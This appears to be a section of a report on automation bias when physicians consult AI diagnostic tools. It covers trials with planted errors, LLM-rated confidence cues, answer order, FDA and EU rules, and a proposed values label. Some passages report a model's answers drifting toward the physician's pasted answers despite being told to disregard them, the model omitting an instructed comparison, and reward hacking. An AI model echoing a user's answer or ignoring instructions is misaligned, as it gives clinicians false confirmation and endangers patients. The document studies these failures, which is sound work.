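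Malpractice claims are an even narrower source of evidence. A claim requires an injured patient, and no one can trace the injury to AI advice unless they know the physician consulted the tool and can recover its answer. That may be impossible if the physician used a chatbot on a personal phone. The number of claims is therefore a poor guide to how often physicians follow wrong AI advice.

Reports of AI helping clinicians are easier to find than reports of it misleading them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool she was using, AI Consult, and says she would have missed the sound "on any other day". If the tool had instead led her to overlook the defect, she would probably have had no reason to connect the mistake to the tool.

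## Workflow changes and rules meant to limit undue influence

Incident reports can miss advice that changed a decision without anyone noticing, so hospitals have reason to limit such influence before it affects a patient. Developers can change the outcome a risk model is trained to predict, regroup a rubric's criteria or keep advertisements out of a model's input. A hospital that buys a finished tool usually can't do any of this, but it can change when physicians see the advice and what appears beside it. Governments can set conditions that a tool must meet before hospitals use it.

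### A traffic light beside the advice

A general warning can make physicians reject good advice along with bad. A warning about a particular recommendation might avoid this if it appears mainly beside wrong recommendations.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating with a colored light, based on the average judgment of three LLMs.

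The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed vignettes was about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered average scores by 14 points, so the 7.6-point gain suggests the cues may have prevented about half of the harm. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

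The 7.6-point figure covers all six vignettes, so it can't show whether the cues also led physicians to reject some sound advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because the same group saw both. Only the light could help physicians tell good advice from bad, since the benchmark figure is a general warning.

### Errors that models share

Planted errors may be the easiest for other models to flag. The researchers wrote them, so an LLM that works through the case will probably reach a different answer and rate the recommendation low. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from a misleading detail in the case or a gap in the medical literature. Other LLMs learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

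According to the registration that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed before the trial, the three raters would be Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was the model that gave the advice. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. In it, ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 80%, and each model rates advice at 95% if it matches the model's own answer and at 50% if it doesn't.

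| Recommendation | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Orange |
| Planted error | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Red |
| GPT-5.1's own mistake, which the others don't share | 95% | 50% | 50% | 65% | Red |
| Mistake that all three share | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Orange |

The shared mistake gets the same light as sound advice. A physician who doubted it would now see a 95% rating beside it and might stop doubting. Researchers could find out how often this happens by repeating the trial with mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself.

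A red light would also be weaker evidence of an error in a clinic, where a smaller share of the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights mark a real error. When 4% are wrong, only 27% of red lights do, and physicians might learn to ignore them as they ignore sepsis alerts.

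### Who answers first

A hospital can also ask physicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. The trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to set its analysis beside the physician's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps.

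| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| Physician first, AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, physician second | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% | – |

The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, based on 30 answers. This score did not differ significantly from the scores of physicians who used the AI.

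The 75% comes from the physician-first group's initial answers. Their improvement to 82% therefore combines the effects of the AI's help and a second look at the case. These effects can't be separated because no group took a second look without AI.

Whether physicians consulted the AI first or second made no significant difference to the overall score (3.0 points in favor of AI first, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect the patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Consulting the AI second raised the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

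The trial therefore provides no evidence that answering first makes physicians more accurate. But it wasn't a good test of whether answering first protects them from wrong advice, because the AI was usually right and the researchers did not deliberately add errors to its advice.

In an earlier trial with the same vignettes, access to ordinary GPT-4 had barely raised physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the larger gain in their trial to their custom instructions. Cusacovich and colleagues also suggest that AI may help more as part of a collaborative workflow, or when physicians are trained in AI. Experience with AI could also explain some of the gain, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's.

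### An AI that has already seen the physician's answer

A second opinion is more useful if it is independent. In the physician-first group, physicians pasted their answers into the tool along with the case, and the researchers instructed the model to disregard those answers during its own analysis.

The model's answers appear to have shifted toward the physicians'. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the model had seen the physician's answers with 29 in which it had not. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

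The 3% is surprisingly low, because the physicians in that group could read the AI's five diagnoses before they gave their own three. They may have deliberately added something new, or the researchers may have counted only close matches. The simulation with 61 published case records was a cleaner test, because it gave the models the same case with and without a clinician's answer. A clinician's wrong list made several models less likely to name the correct diagnosis.

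Physicians take an AI's agreement as confirmation. In the two groups, 96% and 97% of participants said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. If the model is partly repeating what the physician typed, some of that confidence is unjustified.

Instructions to the model don't reliably solve the problem. In 10% of the physician-first cases, the model left out the comparison of the two analyses that the researchers had told it to display. Ordinary software could keep the two analyses separate by saving the physician's answer, sending the model only the case, and then showing both answers side by side.

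Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a physician who sees 20 patients a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes a day. The added time might be shorter in practice, since most physicians form an impression anyway and would only have to record it. But even one extra minute would be a lot in clinics like those in the Chinese trial, where a consultation lasts about four minutes.

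### When resisting the AI lowers accuracy

If an AI alone does at least as well as physicians who use it, teaching them to resist its advice could make their decisions worse.

Consider only the cases in which the physician or the AI is right at first, but not both. Let q be the share of these in which the AI is right. A physician who always accepts the AI's answer will be right in a share q of these cases. If she uses her own judgment, that share is

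q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR.

Her judgment does better than automatic acceptance when

RSR/(1 − RAIR) > q/(1 − q).

The left side is the rate at which she rejects bad advice divided by the rate at which she rejects good advice. The right side is the odds that the AI is the one that is right.

In the dermatology study of citations, physicians rejected 65% of the AI's bad advice and 36% of its good advice. At those rates, their judgment would have beaten automatic acceptance only if the AI had been right in less than 64% of these cases. It was right in 78% (171 of 219), so automatic acceptance would have produced 171 right answers, compared with 141 from the physicians' judgment.

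The reverse was true in the complex sepsis vignettes, where physicians who saw the system's recommendation but could depart from it did far better than they would have by always following it.

The argument for deferring is that if careful tests show a tool is right more often than the physician when the two disagree, patients are better off when the physician accepts its answer, even if that feels uncomfortable. Physicians are also poor at knowing when to make an exception, as the dermatology figures show.

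The argument against deferring is that such tests can leave out what the physician contributes. The vignettes in the Everett trial already contained the history, examination findings and test results. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that physicians in practice have to gather this information, and that LLMs may have an advantage on written cases because they often learn from similar ones. The AI's score therefore measures how well it reasons from a good summary. In the invented sepsis case, the physician can see the woman's swollen legs and the model can't, so a high score on complete summaries is no reason to order the fluid.

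The test also has to measure the right outcome. A care-management algorithm might predict bills better than any physician, but a physician who deferred to it for that reason would be judging every patient by expected bills rather than health needs.

Deferring to the tool makes sense for tasks where it gets all the important information and has outperformed physicians on similar patients, by a measure that reflects good care. Reading a standard image might qualify. Resisting its advice is more valuable when the physician knows something the tool doesn't, or when the patient is unlike those in the tests. For open-ended tasks such as a management plan, physicians can combine their own answer with the tool's, which worked best in the NOHARM trial.

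A hospital can store the physician's first answer and the AI's answer separately, then check later which was right. This comparison is a good reason to have physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer in at least a sample of cases, even if doing so doesn't improve their accuracy.

### Which software escapes review in the United States

The FDA regulates software that legally counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, though the guidance isn't legally binding. Software escapes device review if it meets all four of these criteria:

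1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

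The FDA's examples show where it draws the line.

| Software | Treatment under the January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Warning about a drug interaction | Not a device if the professional can review its basis |
| Ranked list of treatments | Not a device if the professional can review its basis |
| One recommended antibiotic, based on symptoms and past treatment | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
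| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Same as for the antibiotic |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Detection of abnormalities in a medical image | Device |

The examples don't include an LLM that answers physicians' questions. Such a tool could meet the first three criteria, but it is less clear how a physician would independently review the basis for its answers.

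The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. The revision introduced the leniency toward single recommendations and dropped automation bias and urgency from the discussion of the third criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the latter change widens the range of software that can avoid device status. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, is more restrained and calls the updates "incremental" in its full title. Automation bias and urgency remain in the discussion of the fourth criterion, which is one reason a sepsis alarm is still a device.

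The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. The agency therefore doesn't accept that a professional can independently review advice for a time-critical decision.

The pathology experiment supports part of this, since reliance rose under time pressure. But in the trial of AI-trained physicians and the dermatology study, wrong advice also misled physicians who had time to check it, so time alone doesn't prevent the bias. A tool can therefore meet the fourth criterion even when physicians don't judge its advice independently.

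### Article 14 and the new European dates

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under device law.

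As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

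Many tools could remain exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. A sepsis model sold to a private hospital in 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 as long as its design does not change significantly.

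The duties may also change. Lawmakers rejected a plan to move medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules, but the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify the limits. Separately, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

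Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the awareness rule focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. A company could show a warning on every screen and claim that users were aware, while a hospital ranked its clinicians by how many alerts they left unresolved.

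The first Qazi trial supports their concern, since planted errors lowered scores even among physicians trained to question an LLM.

### Whether regulators examine a tool's objective

Neither set of rules requires a company to prove that the goal its tool in effect pursues is good care.

The FDA's disclosure recommendations come closest to addressing this problem. The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the tool's purpose, inputs, logic, development data and validation results. A physician who read that a "health need" score came from a model of future costs could object. But the company chooses what to validate the tool against, and it could use costs there too. For software that remains a device, the FDA assesses safety and effectiveness. That assessment could expose a poor target if the company has to test the tool against an independent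 measure of illness.

None of the four criteria concerns who paid for the tool. The guidance also says it doesn't address labeling requirements for decision support distributed by or on behalf of a drug company.

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include "what the system is designed to optimise for". The documentation for a cost-based algorithm would have to name cost, so an assessor could readily ask whether cost is a good measure of illness.

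Because that requirement covers what the designers intended, it would be less useful against reward hacking, which is unintended. The documentation also goes to regulators and assessors, so the physician who receives the advice may never see it.

### Labels for the values in a tool

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer, Bhat and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) proposes a label called Values In the Model (VIM) that would give physicians some of this information.

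The main example is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes, while an insurer's tool recommends physical therapy and waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so checking them for errors wouldn't reveal the difference in priorities.

On the label, developers would disclose whether they designed the tool to favor a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital paid for each service. The label would also report how the tool behaved in independent tests on a large library of vignettes in which reasonable values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same vignettes, and the label would show which group's majority choices the tool's answers most resemble.

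The vignettes would have no answer key. In one, a young woman hospitalized with heart complications of anorexia refuses nutritional supplements, and the physician must decide whether to insert a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% favored protecting her autonomy and 53% favored preventing imminent harm. Fourteen LLMs also disagreed with one another.

Testing could verify how a specific version of a tool behaves on these vignettes. For example, a model could recommend the more aggressive option in 60% of them while physicians choose it in 40%. With 100 vignettes, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 10 percentage points, so the label could show large leanings but not small ones. It could also show unusual consistency, such as the models had in the test of 50 ethical dilemmas.

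Testing could not verify what the developer says it intended. An inspector would need to see the system prompt, the training rewards and any contracts with sponsors to do that. A general test library also would not reveal that a tool favors one company's drug, unless testers compared the tool's answers with and without the sponsor's material.

A label could also become inaccurate if a hospital adds its own instructions to the model after the test, or if the developer updates it. Goldberg and colleagues expect the vignettes to end up in the training data of new models, so they recommend replacing them regularly. They also support logging AI recommendations in real care, along with the clinical context, which would let a hospital check whether a tool's behavior with patients matches its label.

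Even an accurate label might not change decisions. Unlike a general warning, though, it would show the physician which way a tool leans. If she knows it favors aggressive care, she can look harder at its recommendations to treat and more readily accept its recommendations to wait. The benchmark figure in the traffic-light trial was also a kind of label, but it described accuracy rather than values, and physicians saw it together with the lights. A trial could give physicians the same advice with and without a VIM label, then measure whether the label moved their choices closer to what their patients wanted.
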